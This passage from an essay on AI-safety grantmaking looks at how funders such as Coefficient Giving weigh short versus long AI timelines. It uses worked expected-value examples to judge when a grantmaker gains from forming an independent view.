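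In the published list, only seven applicants received more from a Speculation Grant than the recommenders would later have given them, by a total of $0.85 million. Two grants account for most of that. A laboratory at the Australian National University got $480,000, and the recommenders would have given it $32,000. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute got $260,000, against a recommendation of $53,000. It's impossible to say yet who was right, but the excess was modest, and in exchange many applicants got some money months sooner.

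The fund has also started dividing its budget by subject. Its 2026 plans include themed rounds with their own recommenders and $2 million to $4 million each, according to Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that early-stage AI work needs many more funders and evaluators, since most grants will achieve little and a few will achieve enough to justify the rest. More funders would give applicants more chances, but would protect the field from a mistaken timeline only if they didn't all get their timelines from the same people.

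### Should everyone plan for short timelines?

Coefficient Giving acts on short timelines without asking its staff to believe in them. In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team to work out what the funder should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. The team appears as "Short Timelines Special Projects" in Longterm Wiki's copy of the funder's fund page. Coefficient Giving explains in its scaling announcement that its other AI teams specialise by subject and hedge across different timelines.

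Someone on this team could have a median of 2040 and still do the job well. She needs a detailed picture of what would happen if AI came by 2029, including which projects could finish in time and who would run them, but she doesn't have to think it's likely. Her employer still has to consider how likely it is when deciding how many people and how much money to give the team.

Some people think early AI should get most of the attention in any case. Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts Cotra defers to, argues that people can have more influence if AI comes soon. Fewer people are working on that scenario, he says, and it's easier to plan for because less will have changed by then. He also expects early AI to be more dangerous, and thinks most work is more valuable when the danger is greater. He thinks work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI comes later, and that this is less true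 the other way round.

The last point changes the arithmetic a lot. With an 18% chance of early AI, a project that helps only in that case had to do 4.6 times as much good as one that helps only if AI comes later. Suppose instead that the early project does half as much good as the late one if AI comes late, and the late project does a tenth as much good as the early one if AI comes early. The early project then has to do only about 2.5 times as much good in its own case as the late project does in its own. If the two fractions are swapped, it has to do about 8 times as much. So two people who agree on the date can make opposite choices because they disagree about how useful each project would be in the other case. A grantmaker may be able to check that by looking at what became of older projects.

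Toby Ord, who favours planning with broad timelines, believes that people working on AI safety already hedge strongly against early AI. He thinks they should put more into slow projects, such as founding organisations, building movements and doing foundational research, because these can have a large effect if there is time for them. In his example, a book with a one-in-five chance of coming out too late still has 80% of its expected value, and it may be worth more than that if few other people are doing such work.

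One of Ord's readers disagreed about the hedging, having seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if AI came soon. This reader also thought that short timelines made alignment research look worse, since researchers would be less likely to finish it, and preferred work that would slow AI down. Here again, a belief about the date isn't enough to choose a grant.

Greenblatt takes one objection especially seriously. Some people think a large share of effort should go towards making the future good as well as preventing disaster, and that this work has more leverage if AI comes later. He doubts both claims but says he is very uncertain. His argument about neglect also gets weaker if people act on it. He was writing mainly about what individuals should work on, but if every large funder moved its money to projects for 2028, projects for 2038 would become neglected.

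### Decisions that repay a view

Whether forming a view is worth a grantmaker's time depends on how many grants it delays and how many it improves. If half the research areas in a portfolio do 3 units of good per dollar and half do 1, spreading the money evenly yields an average of 2. A grantmaker who studies the areas, sorts them correctly 70% of the time and funds only the ones she considers better would get 2.4, which is 20% more.

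If she normally recommends $10 million a year, a month of study delays about $830,000 in grants. If the delay destroys all their value, her 20% improvement has to apply to more than $4 million of later grants to make up for the loss. If the delayed grants keep 80% of their value, it has to apply to only about $830,000. So a month spent on a single $200,000 grant is hard to justify. Six months spent on a $25 million programme, like the one Cotra designed, would delay $5 million in grants, and a 20% improvement to the programme would be worth $5 million. That would break even if the delayed grants lost all their value, and do much better in the more likely case that they kept 80% of it. Her actual improvement might have been closer to 5%, or zero.

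An independent view is therefore most useful to people who write calls for proposals, pick the gap a new organisation should fill, or divide a budget between teams, because each of these judgements affects dozens of grants. It also helps whoever chooses the advisers, who needs to recognise when three of them are repeating a fourth. For most renewals, and for projects that look good whether AI comes in 2028 or 2038, Cotra's quick heuristics are probably good enough.

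A grantmaker can form a view on questions other than when advanced AI will arrive. Cotra's benchmark programme didn't depend on her median timeline, since she was paying for evidence that would be useful to people with any timeline. She did need to know why existing tests were too easy and what a harder one would reveal. A grantmaker with a few weeks to spare could pick one question that will keep coming up in her grants, preferably one that no colleague has studied. She should also find out beforehand who will have time to argue with her about the answer.
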